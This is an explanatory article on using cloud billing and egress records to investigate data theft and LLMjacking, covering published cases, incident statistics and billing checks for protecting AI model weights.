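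The case involved no theft, and because it was one person's project, it can't show how a company with a finance department would respond. It does show how useful the bill can be once someone reads it. Hunt could see from Azure's cost data that one storage account was responsible for 98 per cent of his bandwidth costs, and when the increase began. He then turned on request logs, which identified the file only because people were still downloading it.

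Hunt later set up a budget with cost alerts and a separate alert for when the storage account sends more than 50 gigabytes in a day. The traffic alert is better suited to detecting theft because it uses the storage account's own traffic figures, so it isn't delayed by the billing system and works whatever the price of data transfer. The stolen 500-gigabyte archive is ten times that limit.

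## Investigations that used the bill as evidence

Hunt's large bill came from an accident. Investigators have also used billing records to study suspected intrusions, but only a few have published the details. Their conclusions vary widely in strength, depending mainly on how closely the billed amount matches the size of the data that may have been stolen.

### The 75-cent discrepancy of 1986

The best-known case is older than the commercial cloud. In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer, had just begun managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which charged its researchers for computer time. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Stoll recalls that a colleague asked him to find out why the books were 75 cents short for the previous month, when charges came to $2,387.

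Stoll found that someone had added a user account without a billing address, so the laboratory's accounting program had nobody to charge for a few seconds of computer time. This looked like a clerical mistake until another computer centre complained that somebody at the laboratory had tried to break into its machine. Stoll then connected printers to the incoming lines to record what the intruder typed. Months of tracing led to Markus Hess in Hanover, West Germany, who had been selling what he found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

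The missing 75 cents was about 0.03 per cent of the month's charges, far too little to trigger a modern cost alert. Stoll's colleague noticed it because the books were supposed to balance to the cent. A cloud customer has no exact figure to check egress against, because nobody knows in advance how much data should leave. The closest equivalent is to compare the billed bytes with the flow logs, but the two can differ by several per cent even when nobody has tampered with either.

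The discrepancy gave Stoll a reason to investigate, but it didn't prove that anyone had broken in. It concerned stolen computer time rather than stolen data, so the case is a better precedent for following up small accounting errors than for measuring a theft.

### A jump in six months of traffic

*Amazon Web Services*, an article by the digital forensics firm Stroz Friedberg, describes a more direct use of the bill. The firm often starts an AWS investigation in Cost Explorer, the AWS cost console. An investigator sets the console to daily figures, then selects S3 and the group of usage types for data sent to the internet. The console charts cost and gigabytes separately.

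In the firm's main example, the second chart shows 300 gigabytes leaving on 3 December 2021, far more than on any other day in six months. The investigator then grouped the usage by operation, which Cost Explorer allows even when object-level logging is off. The 300 gigabytes fell under GetObject, the operation that downloads a file from S3.

This makes some innocent explanations less likely, because someone had downloaded stored files on a day that stood out from half a year of similar records. But the console doesn't show which files were downloaded or who downloaded them, and a new supplier collecting a large dataset would produce the same chart. Stroz Friedberg concludes only that the transfer was abnormal and gave investigators a narrower period to examine. The article doesn't say what the transfer was, so the example demonstrates the method without confirming a theft.

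At AWS's current list price, 300 gigabytes would cost at most $27. A default AWS anomaly alert wouldn't send an email for that amount, and a finance team would have little reason to ask about it. The investigators found the jump because they already suspected something and looked at the number of gigabytes transferred.

The method depends on costs that are normally steady. Kroll's *Effective AWS Incident Response* (2023), guidance from another investigations firm, states that most cloud environments have fairly level costs because data moving in and out averages out over time. Large-scale copying increases data transfer and computing, which can visibly raise costs. Kroll therefore recommends billing reports as evidence of the timeline and cause of a suspected theft.

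The claim about the timeline is well founded because each row of the bill has a date. A bill can show that a transfer and an intrusion happened on the same day, but investigators need another record to show that the intruder made the transfer. Kroll seems to accept this, because elsewhere in the guidance it attributes the value of an investigation to the combination of records rather than to any single log.

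One of Kroll's own cases also shows how a level baseline can mislead. Intruders moved from a client's internal network into its cloud systems and copied data out over several years. Kroll found them with monitoring software on the client's machines and doesn't mention billing in its account of the case. If a thief takes a similar amount every month for years, the stolen data becomes part of the average, and a chart of only the last six or twelve months may look normal.

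Neither firm reports how often it checked a bill and found nothing useful. Both sell investigations and have more reason to publish successes than failures, so their articles can show that the method sometimes works but not how often. Stroz Friedberg acknowledges that some activity that looked malicious came from employees' mistakes or badly configured systems.

### When the billed volume matches the size of the store

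Stroz Friedberg's second example supports a stronger conclusion. A company had accidentally left an S3 bucket open to the public and wanted to know whether anyone had copied its contents. Object-level logging was off, but Cost Explorer showed 26.17 gigabytes transferred to the internet on 16 May 2022, compared with a daily average of just under 1 gigabyte over the previous year. The bucket held just over 26 gigabytes, so Stroz Friedberg inferred that someone had probably copied every file in it.

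An investigator can express the comparison as a ratio:

copy ratio = (billed volume − normal volume) ÷ size of the data store

A ratio near 1 is consistent with one complete copy, and a ratio near 2 with two. If the usual 1 gigabyte also left on 16 May, the excess was about 25.2 gigabytes and the ratio was about 0.97. That is slightly less than one complete copy, though the usual traffic may have been lighter that day. Compression is unlikely to explain the difference, because S3 sends files as they are stored.

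The inference is strong because there was no obvious reason for one day's traffic to match the amount in storage unless somebody had copied the whole bucket. Public access also meant that an outsider could have copied it. But the match alone can't distinguish a complete copy from repeated downloads of one large file, or from a transfer out of another bucket in the same account.

The company could narrow these possibilities with other parts of its billing record:

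| Check | Result that supports a complete copy |
|---|---|
| S3 usage report, which lists the bucket for each quantity | The exposed bucket accounts for nearly all the extra gigabytes |
| Number of download requests that day | The rise is at least as large as the number of files in the bucket |
| Storage usage for the same date | The bucket was about 26 gigabytes on 16 May, not only when investigators measured it |
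| Units of both figures | The gigabytes on the bill and in the bucket's size are the same unit |

The request count is useful because a download program normally makes at least one request for each file. If the bucket held 40,000 small photographs and the day's requests rose by 40,000, repeated downloads of one video would not explain the increase well. Programs that split large files into pieces make more requests, so a count above the number of files is still consistent with a complete copy.

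The storage check matters when weeks have passed since the transfer. AWS bills storage in gigabyte-months, so a 26-gigabyte bucket adds about 0.84 gigabyte-months (26 ÷ 31) for each day in May. An investigator with daily billing rows can multiply the figure for the day of the transfer by the number of days in the month to find the bucket's size that day.

Mismatched units could make different amounts of data look equal, or equal amounts look different. If one figure of 26 were in gigabytes and the other in gibibytes, the amounts would differ by almost 2 gigabytes.

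Even a perfect match wouldn't identify who copied the bucket. It could have been a criminal, a security researcher or an automated program that indexes open buckets. That may not matter much to a company deciding whether to warn the people whose data was in the files. If all the files were probably copied, the company has no good basis for warning only some of those people.

The transfer might also have cost nothing. The account normally sent just under 1 gigabyte a day, or about 30 gigabytes a month, and the copy would have raised the month's total to about 56. AWS's current free allowance is 100 gigabytes a month. If the account's other services sent little, the cost chart would show zero for the whole month, while the chart of gigabytes would show a single day at 26 times the usual level.

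Stroz Friedberg lists several limits of the method. Free allowances, volume discounts, advance commitments, and monthly or annual charges can all distort the cost figures. The firm also warns against using Cost Explorer for live monitoring because the data arrives late. It suggests AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection instead, but that tool has the same delay.

### Testing an extortionist's claim

Criminals who break into a company's cloud storage often demand money and claim to hold a specific amount of its data. Stroz Friedberg has seen this with both S3 and RDS, the AWS database service, and uses the bill to test such claims. In the firm's hypothetical example, an extortionist claims to have taken 250 gigabytes from S3. If Cost Explorer shows a transfer of about that size at about the right time, and no legitimate business activity explains it, the extortionist probably has that much data.

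The value of a match depends on how often the same jump would appear if the claim were false:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of a match if true ÷ chance of a match if false)

Suppose the company initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Assume that a real theft would leave a visible match 80 per cent of the time, since some routes leave no charge or quantity on the victim's bill. An unrelated and unexplained jump of the right size might appear 2 per cent of the time in a quiet account, and 40 per cent of the time in a busy account where engineers often move large files.

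| Result of the check | Quiet account | Busy account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is true after a match | 98 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Chance the claim is true after no match | 17 per cent | 25 per cent |

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a match is more convincing in an account with little traffic. A missing match makes the claim less likely but doesn't disprove it. The extortionist might have taken the data before the period the company checked, copied it from a laptop or a supplier, or compressed it on a server before sending it. The company should check for each of these before telling its customers that the claim is a bluff.

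An intruder who can list the files in a bucket can add up their sizes without downloading any of them, so even a very accurate claim about the volume stolen could describe data that never left. The bill is particularly useful for checking such a claim, because listing files doesn't create hundreds of gigabytes of download traffic. However, an intruder who could also read the billing pages might choose a figure that fits a legitimate transfer, so the company still needs to look for an innocent explanation of any match.

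A match doesn't show which files the extortionist has either. The company can ask for a sample and check whether the files came from the data store where traffic rose. A few genuine files show that the extortionist had some access, and the billed volume helps show whether a large amount of data was copied. The company needs both because an extortionist with only a few real files may claim to have millions.

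### A file too small for the bill to show

The comparison is almost useless when the stolen data is small. Cado Security's *Case Study Continued*, the last part of a series written with Invictus Incident Response, describes an intruder who found a file of login credentials in a public S3 bucket. The server access log recorded the download. One minute later, at 21:23 UTC on 26 October 2022, the intruder logged in to the AWS account, then created a new user and connected to a server.

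The intruder then created a new bucket and copied staff.txt, an 802-byte file containing data from a database, into it from a compromised server. The company had enabled object-level logs for its existing buckets, but the new one had neither these nor server access logs. The investigators turned to the bill as a last resort.

Cost Explorer showed that S3 had sent about 200 megabytes to the internet on 26 October. Cado Security concluded that data had left AWS from an S3 bucket during the relevant period, and that the company had to assume the thief had taken the file.

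The first conclusion is probably true but shows little about staff.txt. The credentials file had also left S3 that day, presumably for a computer outside AWS, so the conclusion would hold even if staff.txt had never left. The day's traffic was about 250,000 times the size of staff.txt, so the total would look the same whether or not the file left.

The second conclusion is sensible, but for reasons unrelated to the bill. The intruder had stolen credentials, had reached the server that held the data and had deliberately copied the file. An 802-byte file is also short enough to read on a screen. The company would have had to assume a theft even if the bill had shown no S3 traffic.

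Two billing records with more detail might have helped. The daily total covers all of 26 October, but the intruder's known activity began at about 21:22. Hourly data would have shown how much of the 200 megabytes left in the last few hours of the day. The intruder had just created an S3 bucket to hold one small file. If the S3 usage report listed outgoing internet traffic from that bucket, someone had very probably downloaded the file.

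Cado Security recommends enabling object-level logs, at least for sensitive data. In this case the company had already enabled them for every existing bucket, but the setting didn't cover the intruder's new bucket. A setting that automatically includes future buckets would cover it.

Cado Security describes an incident discovered during an account audit, but it is unclear whether the attack was real. The tiny file and orderly sequence of events would also fit a staged teaching exercise, though small files and simple attacks occur in real companies too. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a staged attack would be weaker evidence of how often investigators need the bill.

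In this case, Cado Security credits the method to an article by Aon, which owned Stroz Friedberg at the time, so Cado's and Stroz Friedberg's examples probably have the same origin.

### The allegations at the US labour board

The most prominent and least settled case concerns the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that runs union elections and handles complaints about unfair labour practices. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked in its IT department, alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting initiative, had gained extensive access to the agency's systems and that sensitive data had left them. His sworn declaration is in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

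Berulis drew on several kinds of record, of which billing was only one:

| Date he gives, 2025 | What Berulis reported | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 March | A jump in outgoing traffic with no matching incoming traffic | Network equipment made by Palo Alto |
| About 5 March | Missing records, and a network monitor switched off | Azure |
| 7 March | Billing up 8 per cent in a month, with no new resources listed | Billing report |
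| About 11 March | Network output in the previous week above any earlier level | Measurements from NxGen, the case management system |
| 17 March | No way to analyse outgoing traffic, because tools were missing or misconfigured | The network team |
| 19 March | Jumps in storage charges, and charges linked to resources no longer in Azure | Billing records |

Berulis estimated that about 10 gigabytes left. He saw gigabytes leaving NxGen and then a similar jump in traffic leaving the agency's network. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the traffic left between about 3 and 4 a.m. on 4 March and that staff later tied it to one of the new accounts. In his declaration, however, Berulis states that he couldn't tell which accounts DOGE used, which files left or where they went.

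The 8 per cent rise in the NLRB's cloud bill can't be the charge for sending 10 gigabytes. At Azure's current list price of $0.087 a gigabyte, that transfer would cost 87 cents, or nothing if it fell within the free monthly allowance. For 87 cents to raise a bill by 8 per cent, the earlier bill would have to be about $11. The NLRB's projected budget is about $285 million, so its cloud bill is surely much larger than $11.

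Berulis thought the rise might mean that someone had briefly run an expensive resource and then removed it, or had switched existing resources to a more expensive use without approval. This fits his report of an unfamiliar software container, which the agency's lead developer told him their teams didn't use. He didn't present the rise as a transfer charge.

However, the different lengths of the months could explain the increase more simply. The declaration doesn't specify which months Berulis compared. If he compared a forecast for March with the total for February, the three extra days would raise the bill by 10.7 per cent even if daily use stayed the same. If he compared January with February, the growth came before DOGE's alleged arrival on 3 March. If he compared the first week of each month, neither problem would apply and the 8 per cent increase would be more notable, though ordinary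 work could still cause a change that small.

The absence of new resources is also ambiguous. Microsoft's cost data includes deleted resources, so a container that ran for an hour should normally still have a row. If Berulis used a complete report, the missing row is evidence against a short-lived resource and leaves his other explanation, a change to existing resources. If his report covered only current resources or only some of the agency's subscriptions, it could have omitted a short-lived resource.

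On 19 March he made better use of the billing record when he observed charges linked to resources that no longer existed. A billing record should preserve such charges after someone deletes the resources. But engineers also delete resources when projects end, and the declaration gives neither the amounts nor the dates of use. The billing evidence therefore supports a claim that something in the agency's cloud systems had changed, while the evidence that data left comes from the network equipment and the NxGen measurements.

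Those two records are more persuasive because they measured traffic at different points and, according to Berulis, both showed a rise at about the same time. They don't show whether the transfer was authorised. Berulis wrote that the missing logs made it impossible to prove exactly what data left, and he asked investigators to test his conclusion.

### The agency's denial and the unfinished inquiry

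An NLRB spokesman told NPR (2025) that DOGE had not requested or received access to the agency's systems. He said the agency had investigated Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". A White House spokeswoman said that DOGE staff had worked openly across the executive branch, including at the NLRB.

NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported that internal documents corroborated Berulis's account and that 11 technical experts had reviewed it. Their review makes his concern more credible, but reviewing one person's evidence can't recover missing logs or rule out explanations known only to the agency.

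In May 2025 the agency confirmed that its inspector general was investigating, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*. It also refused FedScoop's requests for records because they concerned an open investigation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Department of Government Efficiency* in April 2026. The report found no evidence that two DOGE staff members assigned to the NLRB had used the NLRB's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, which conflicts with Berulis's account of a visit in early March. GAO didn't examine the period before 16 April because it wanted to avoid overlapping with the inspector general, so its finding neither confirms nor refutes the allegations about March.

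GAO also disclosed that the agency had deleted the two staff members' accounts for individual systems before auditors asked to see them, so the auditors couldn't verify what access those accounts had. Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) describes the deletion as a loss of the records that would show what DOGE staff had accessed, which goes further than GAO's findings. The staff members' main network accounts still existed, and GAO found no logins in the sign-in logs for those accounts during the period it studied.

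The inspector general's inquiry has no published outcome. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists five open investigations at the end of March 2026 and reports no findings about DOGE. The one investigation the office closed in the preceding six months concerned an unnamed senior employee, and the report does not connect that case with Berulis. In July 2026, Wired still described the inquiry as ongoing.

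An audit of the agency's security offers some support to each side. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) rates the security programme effective overall. It also recommends that the agency meet federal event-logging requirements and complete a review of its privileged accounts. Those weaknesses make gaps in the records more plausible, but they don't show that anyone removed data.

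Microsoft's records could still narrow the dispute. Berulis told Krebs on Security that he was preparing a request to Microsoft when the agency restricted his access, and that he hoped lawmakers would ask the company for more information. Microsoft should still have the daily cost data for March 2025 until at least 2032. An investigator with access to the agency's billing account could list every resource that first appeared that month, including deleted ones, and check the bandwidth quantity for 4 March.

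A rise of about 10 gigabytes in billed data transfer that day would support the network readings with a record that nobody at the agency could have rewritten. The absence of a rise would be harder to interpret, because the data might have left through a private connection or from a subscription outside that billing account. GAO's report doesn't mention any billing records, and the inspector general hasn't said publicly whether the office has checked them.

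## What incident figures say about thefts seen on the bill

A few published investigations can show that a bill sometimes helps after a data theft, but not what kind of intrusion a bill usually reveals. Collections of incidents are better evidence of that. The collections published in 2026 contain many thefts of computing power, some costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and very few thefts of data.

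### DoiT's six months of incidents

DoiT helps companies manage their cloud spending, and its engineers log the security incidents they handle for customers. *Cloud Cost Anomaly Detection* (Wondergem, 2026) sorts six months of these incidents by cause.

| Provider | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Leaked or unrestricted API keys for Google's AI services | 77% |
| Google Cloud | Leaked service-account keys, used to mine cryptocurrency or run unauthorised machines | 19% |
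| Google Cloud | Hijacked administrator access, used to manipulate billing or lock out administrators | 2% |
| Google Cloud | Data exfiltration through a compromised service account | 2% |
| AWS | Leaked or unrestricted access keys, used to run servers or AI models | 56% |
| AWS | Takeover of a root or administrator account, used to manipulate billing or lock out administrators | 15% |
| AWS | Compromised application, leading to further intrusion or theft of secrets | 15% |
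| AWS | Phishing or spam sent through customers' accounts | 7% |
| AWS | Network attacks that involved no stolen credentials | 7% |

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to show that it has permission to use the service. The provider bills whoever owns the key. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person.

Wondergem doesn't give the number of incidents. The rounded shares are possible only with at least 43 incidents for Google Cloud (split 33, 8, 1 and 1) and at least 27 for AWS. If the Google Cloud total was 43, the 2 per cent for data exfiltration was a single case. Even if those 43 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from under 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent.

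The proportion of data thefts also depends on which incidents are counted. A leaked key for an AI service usually lets a thief run the model but not read the company's stored files, so most of the incidents in the first row probably couldn't have been large data thefts. Without that row, one of the ten remaining Google Cloud incidents was a data theft, which is a less reassuring proportion.

The categories can also hide data theft. An intruder who got in with leaked credentials and both mined cryptocurrency and copied files might be counted only under mining. The AWS list has no row for data exfiltration, yet in one AWS case an intruder took thousands of secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the service that stored them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a similar theft, in which an intruder compromised thousands of credentials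 in under six hours. A few thousand secrets normally fit in a few megabytes, which would cost a fraction of a cent to send, so the transfer charge would not reveal either theft.

DoiT sells the anomaly detection that Wondergem recommends, so it has a reason to emphasise incidents that such a product could catch. The article says the detector caught some incidents immediately, but doesn't say how many, or how many it missed.

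### The price of stolen AI access

Most of the largest bills come from LLMjacking, the use of stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. It estimated that an attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. The first intruders used models that the victim had already enabled. By September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described intruders who resold access to people banned by AI companies or living in sanctioned countries.

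The sums have since grown. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as reporting charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the intruder.

In one case, an intruder used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* links those calls to nearly $1 million in charges, or a little under $2 a call. The keys supplied Jet Night, a service that resold unlimited access for about $60 a month.

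The security company CrowdStrike saw an even faster burst in May 2026. An intruder with a long-lived access key found the AI models blocked, obtained wider permissions, and completed the steps needed to enable the models. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that the intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits slowed the activity. CrowdStrike gave no final bill. Its report also describes "cost harvesting", in which an intruder runs up charges purely to harm the victim, so the theft is bound to appear on the bill.

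Two cases from FOTC, a Google Cloud reseller that sells its own cost monitoring, include more of the timeline. *By the time the invoice arrives, it's too late* (Rosada, 2026) describes a technology group that normally spent about $500 a month on Google Cloud. In May 2026 an intruder used an old service-account key to run Gemini, Google's AI model, and the group's three-day bill came to €500,960. Google sent warnings on the first day, but the engineers were busy running an event and didn't respond until the fourth. In July a small app studio lost about $33,900 in a similar attack, mostly in one day.

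The table compares these charges with the $450 that a 5-terabyte copy adds.

| Case | Charge | Number of 5-terabyte copies for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| App studio, FOTC | $33,900 | 75 |
| One day, Mandiant | Over $100,000 | Over 220 |
| Leaked key for Google's AI services, DoiT | Over $200,000 | Over 440 |
| AWS root account takeover, DoiT | Over $500,000 | Over 1,100 |
| Highest total, Mandiant | Up to $1 million | Up to about 2,200 |

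In extreme cases, stolen AI use costs $100,000 a day, or as much as the 5-terabyte copy every six and a half minutes. But Wondergem reports that some incidents involving leaked keys cost only a few hundred dollars, about the same as the copy.

### Other reasons the bill catches stolen computing

Stolen computing often adds a kind of charge the company has never had. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim wasn't using AI services at all until the intruder switched them on. At the app studio, nearly all of the increase came from a Gemini item that had never appeared on the account. Such an item is normally zero, so even a small charge is suspicious, and DoiT recommends an alert for the first use of any new item. Data theft seldom leaves such a clear sign, because most companies already send some data to the internet.

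Theft of computing also continues until someone stops it, whereas a fast copy of data is usually finished before any cost alert arrives. FOTC's detector raised its alarm at the app studio almost 15 hours after the intruder began using Gemini, because the billing data took that long to arrive, but the studio could still stop the theft that morning.

Other records may be missing when the bill arrives, because customers have to enable detailed storage logs themselves. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* notes that logging the prompts sent to AI models is also optional, and a company that has never used an AI service has little reason to have set up logs for it.

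A large jump in cost can have an innocent cause. FOTC once raised an alert when a customer's daily cost reached 7.6 times its usual level, and the customer confirmed that a planned training run had caused the increase.

A real attack can also make the detector less sensitive to whatever follows. On the second day of the July attack, with spending at $14,200 a day, FOTC's detector scored the increase at only 1.1 standard deviations. The first day had become part of the baseline. An 11-day window with one day at $33,250 and ten at $20 produces the same score:

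mean = $3,041, standard deviation = $10,019

z = (14,200 − 3,041) ÷ 10,019 = 1.1

The article's illustrative chart shows only about $650 for that day, so the amount is uncertain. But any window that includes such a spike will have this problem. Against that baseline, a $450 data transfer would add only about 0.04 to a day's score, so a company recovering from LLMjacking should check its outgoing gigabytes separately. FOTC first tried leaving abnormal days out of the baseline, but the second day's score was too low for it to be excluded. The company now keeps an alert open for several days so that a low score can't downgrade it.

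That check is worthwhile because some intruders take both computing and data. Help Net Security describes an intruder who searched the victim's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns and carried out storage operations connected with data theft. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a Mandiant case, possibly the same one, in which the intruder requested more graphics processors, ran large machines at the victim's expense, and used an AI system to search the victim's data inside the victim's cloud. The processors would make up most of that bill, and the transfer charge might hardly change if only the AI system's answers left the cloud.

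### Intruders who watch the billing pages

Some intruders monitor their victims' bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of an intruder who signed victims up for expensive models and repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get around rate limits. The same intruder checked the provider's billing interface to see how much the victim was being charged. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives the same account. Someone reselling stolen access might want the billing figures to estimate how long the access will last.

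Few people in a company need to see its cloud costs, so if the provider logs visits to the billing pages, the first visit by a service account or an engineer is worth an alert. Deleting a service account doesn't delete its charges, so an alert on the total for the whole project or billing account still counts them.

In another case Mandiant reported, an intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing cloud costs. Such tools often have wide access, and a security team might leave one alone, assuming that finance installed it. Comparing these accounts with a list of tools the company has approved would expose the fake.

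DoiT's figures also include billing manipulation, but they group it with locking out administrators, and Wondergem doesn't separate the two or explain what the manipulation involved. In the AWS case that cost more than $500,000, the intruder reset the root account's password and locked out the real administrators, so an alert would have reached people who couldn't act on it. A company needs a way to prove its identity to the provider without relying on the account under attack.

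### Why the 2 per cent is hard to interpret

A company that works on cloud costs will tend to hear about intrusions that cost a lot. This is a selection effect, meaning that the way incidents enter a collection changes the mix inside it. The effect can be written as:

recorded data thefts ÷ recorded other incidents = (D ÷ R) × (q_D ÷ q_R)

D is the true number of data thefts among DoiT's customers, and R is the true number of other incidents. Each q is the chance that an incident of that kind reaches DoiT's records, which is the chance that anyone notices it multiplied by the chance that DoiT then hears of it.

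The table applies this to one data theft and 42 other incidents, the smallest numbers that fit DoiT's Google Cloud figures. It assumes that 90 per cent of the other incidents are recorded.

| Chance that a data theft reaches the records | True share of data theft |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 9% | 19% |
| 2% | 52% |

These chances are invented, but they show that the same 2 per cent could describe a rare crime or half of all intrusions.

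Data theft may really be rare among these customers. Stolen AI access is easy to sell, while a thief who copies a company's files has to find a buyer or extort the owner. Demand for stolen AI access also seems to be growing. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. In FOTC's May case, investigators concluded that no data had leaked.

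Alternatively, data theft may be common but add too little to the bill for anyone to notice. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that compromised identities played a part in 83 per cent of the compromises it covers, and it describes criminals using stolen credentials for "large-scale, silent data exfiltration". Stolen credentials also dominate DoiT's list, so the two collections may differ more in which of the intruders' later actions people notice than in how the intruders get in.

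The third possibility is that companies find data thefts in other ways, such as a ransom demand or an alert from security software. They would then probably call a lawyer or a forensic firm before a cost consultant. DoiT's list includes spam and network attacks as well as expensive incidents, which suggests that customers also ask DoiT for help with problems other than cost. But those attacks disrupt a business in ways that quietly copying its data does not.

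The Google and CrowdStrike figures can't establish how often data thefts are seen on the bill. Google's figures come from Mandiant clients whose problems were serious enough that they hired investigators, and the published accounts don't say how many clients there were. CrowdStrike's percentages count techniques used against AI systems, not ordinary theft from cloud storage.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

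Three kinds of evidence would give different results depending on which explanation is right.

| Evidence | If data theft is rare | If cheap thefts go unnoticed | If companies find them by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of past egress in randomly chosen accounts | Few jumps that turn out to be theft | Thefts that nobody knew about | Thefts that a security team already knew about |
| Records from forensic firms and insurers for the same customers | Few data thefts | Few data thefts | Many data thefts missing from DoiT's list |
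| Test copies of dummy files | Staff notice most of them | Staff miss most of them | Security tools catch them, even if cost alerts don't |

The search of past egress would be the most informative because it includes accounts with no known incident. Investigators would still need access logs to find out which jumps came from thefts.

Two independent lists of data thefts from the same group of companies would also allow an estimate of how many are missing from both. If cost monitoring finds n₁ thefts, other methods find n₂, and m appear on both lists, then:

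estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 10 thefts found through cost, 40 found by other methods and 4 on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 46 different thefts, so 54 would remain undiscovered. The method assumes that finding a theft one way doesn't make it more likely to be found the other way. Large thefts are probably easier to find both ways, which would make the true total higher than 100.

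DoiT could narrow the range without new research by publishing the number of incidents, how each customer first learned of the intrusion, and how many gigabytes were transferred out. It could also check for unusual egress in the 96 per cent of Google Cloud incidents that it attributes to leaked keys, to see whether some of those intruders also copied data.

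## Billing checks at a frontier AI developer

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. It assumes that few of these firms have tools for detecting stolen data as it leaves, and lists a large bill for outbound traffic among the few things that might reveal the theft. A developer of frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, can't rely on its bill to reveal a theft, because sending out one copy of the 2.1-terabyte model would add only about 0.0018 per cent to its assumed daily spending of $10 million.

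A frontier AI developer knows exactly how large its most valuable files are, and few people have a legitimate reason to copy them. It can therefore compare the gigabytes its cloud providers bill for with a list of the transfers it approved, and investigate any difference.

### Several clouds and a steady flow of checkpoints

A large developer may train models in one cloud provider's data centres, serve customers from another's and run some of its own. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the controls it adopted with Claude Opus 4, lists attacks on cloud-hosted systems and on cloud providers among the threats to model weights. Anthropic also requires its third-party partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval for model deployments, but the report doesn't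 name the partners.

Each cloud provider issues its own bill, with its own units and delay. The developer's own data centres have no egress bill, so the developer has to use byte counters on their external lines instead. It needs to convert all the figures to the same unit before comparing them. On a day when 60 terabytes move, confusing gigabytes with gibibytes creates a false difference of about 4 terabytes, roughly the size of two stolen models.

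Training alone could plausibly generate 60 terabytes of traffic a day, if a full checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes and the developer copies six a day to a second region. That is about 29 times the size of the finished model. A 3 per cent variation in daily traffic would be 1.8 terabytes, nearly a whole copy, so a check that looks only at the developer's total traffic would miss the theft of a copy.

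### A quiet account for the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security for AI developers. Level 1 should stop most amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At level 2, a company may have untracked copies of its weights on its internal network. At level 3, it keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, on a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data.

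A billing check can only protect copies of the weights that the developer knows about. The developer should keep finished weights in a cloud account used for nothing else. Without a website, training run or customer service, the account should send almost no data to the internet, so a transfer of even 100 gigabytes would stand out.

The servers that answer customers' questions still load the weights, often from storage in the same region. AWS records those reads but doesn't charge for them, so the developer should track the amount of data read separately from its cost. The servers then hold copies of the weights while sending customers a great deal of text. The developer can predict that traffic from the number of tokens its models generate, since each token becomes a few bytes of text plus some formatting. If the bytes sent per token suddenly rise, the servers may be sending out data other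 than answers.

### Adapting AWS's query

In *Identifying security risks using AWS Cost and Usage Report data*, AWS publishes a database query for finding abnormal data transfers. The query searches the billing export for data sent to the internet, to other regions and between availability zones, then totals the daily gigabytes and cost by account, resource, usage type and a few other fields. To run it, a team needs Amazon Athena, a service for searching stored files, and access to the payer account or an administrator account that the payer has authorised.

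Unlike several other queries in the article, this one keeps rows that cost nothing. However, AWS wrote it for customers in general, so a developer guarding weights should change a few things:

| AWS's query | Suggested change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts by cost, then by gigabytes | Sort by gigabytes above the expected amount | Sending a stolen model costs very little |
| Looks for three patterns in the usage type | Add accelerated transfers, private lines, gateways and zero-priced reads from storage | The three patterns miss some of these routes |
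| Covers one billing month | Run it daily and reread the last few days | Some rows arrive late |
| Sets no threshold | Give each account and usage type its own baseline | Normal traffic differs greatly between accounts |

The query also keeps only rows that AWS classifies as data transfer, which may exclude some gateway charges. Copying a dummy file along each route would show which routes the revised query detects.

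Another query in the article lists spending in regions that the company hasn't approved. It suits an account that stores model weights, since that account should need only one or two regions. But the query leaves out usage that cost nothing, so the developer should remove that filter.

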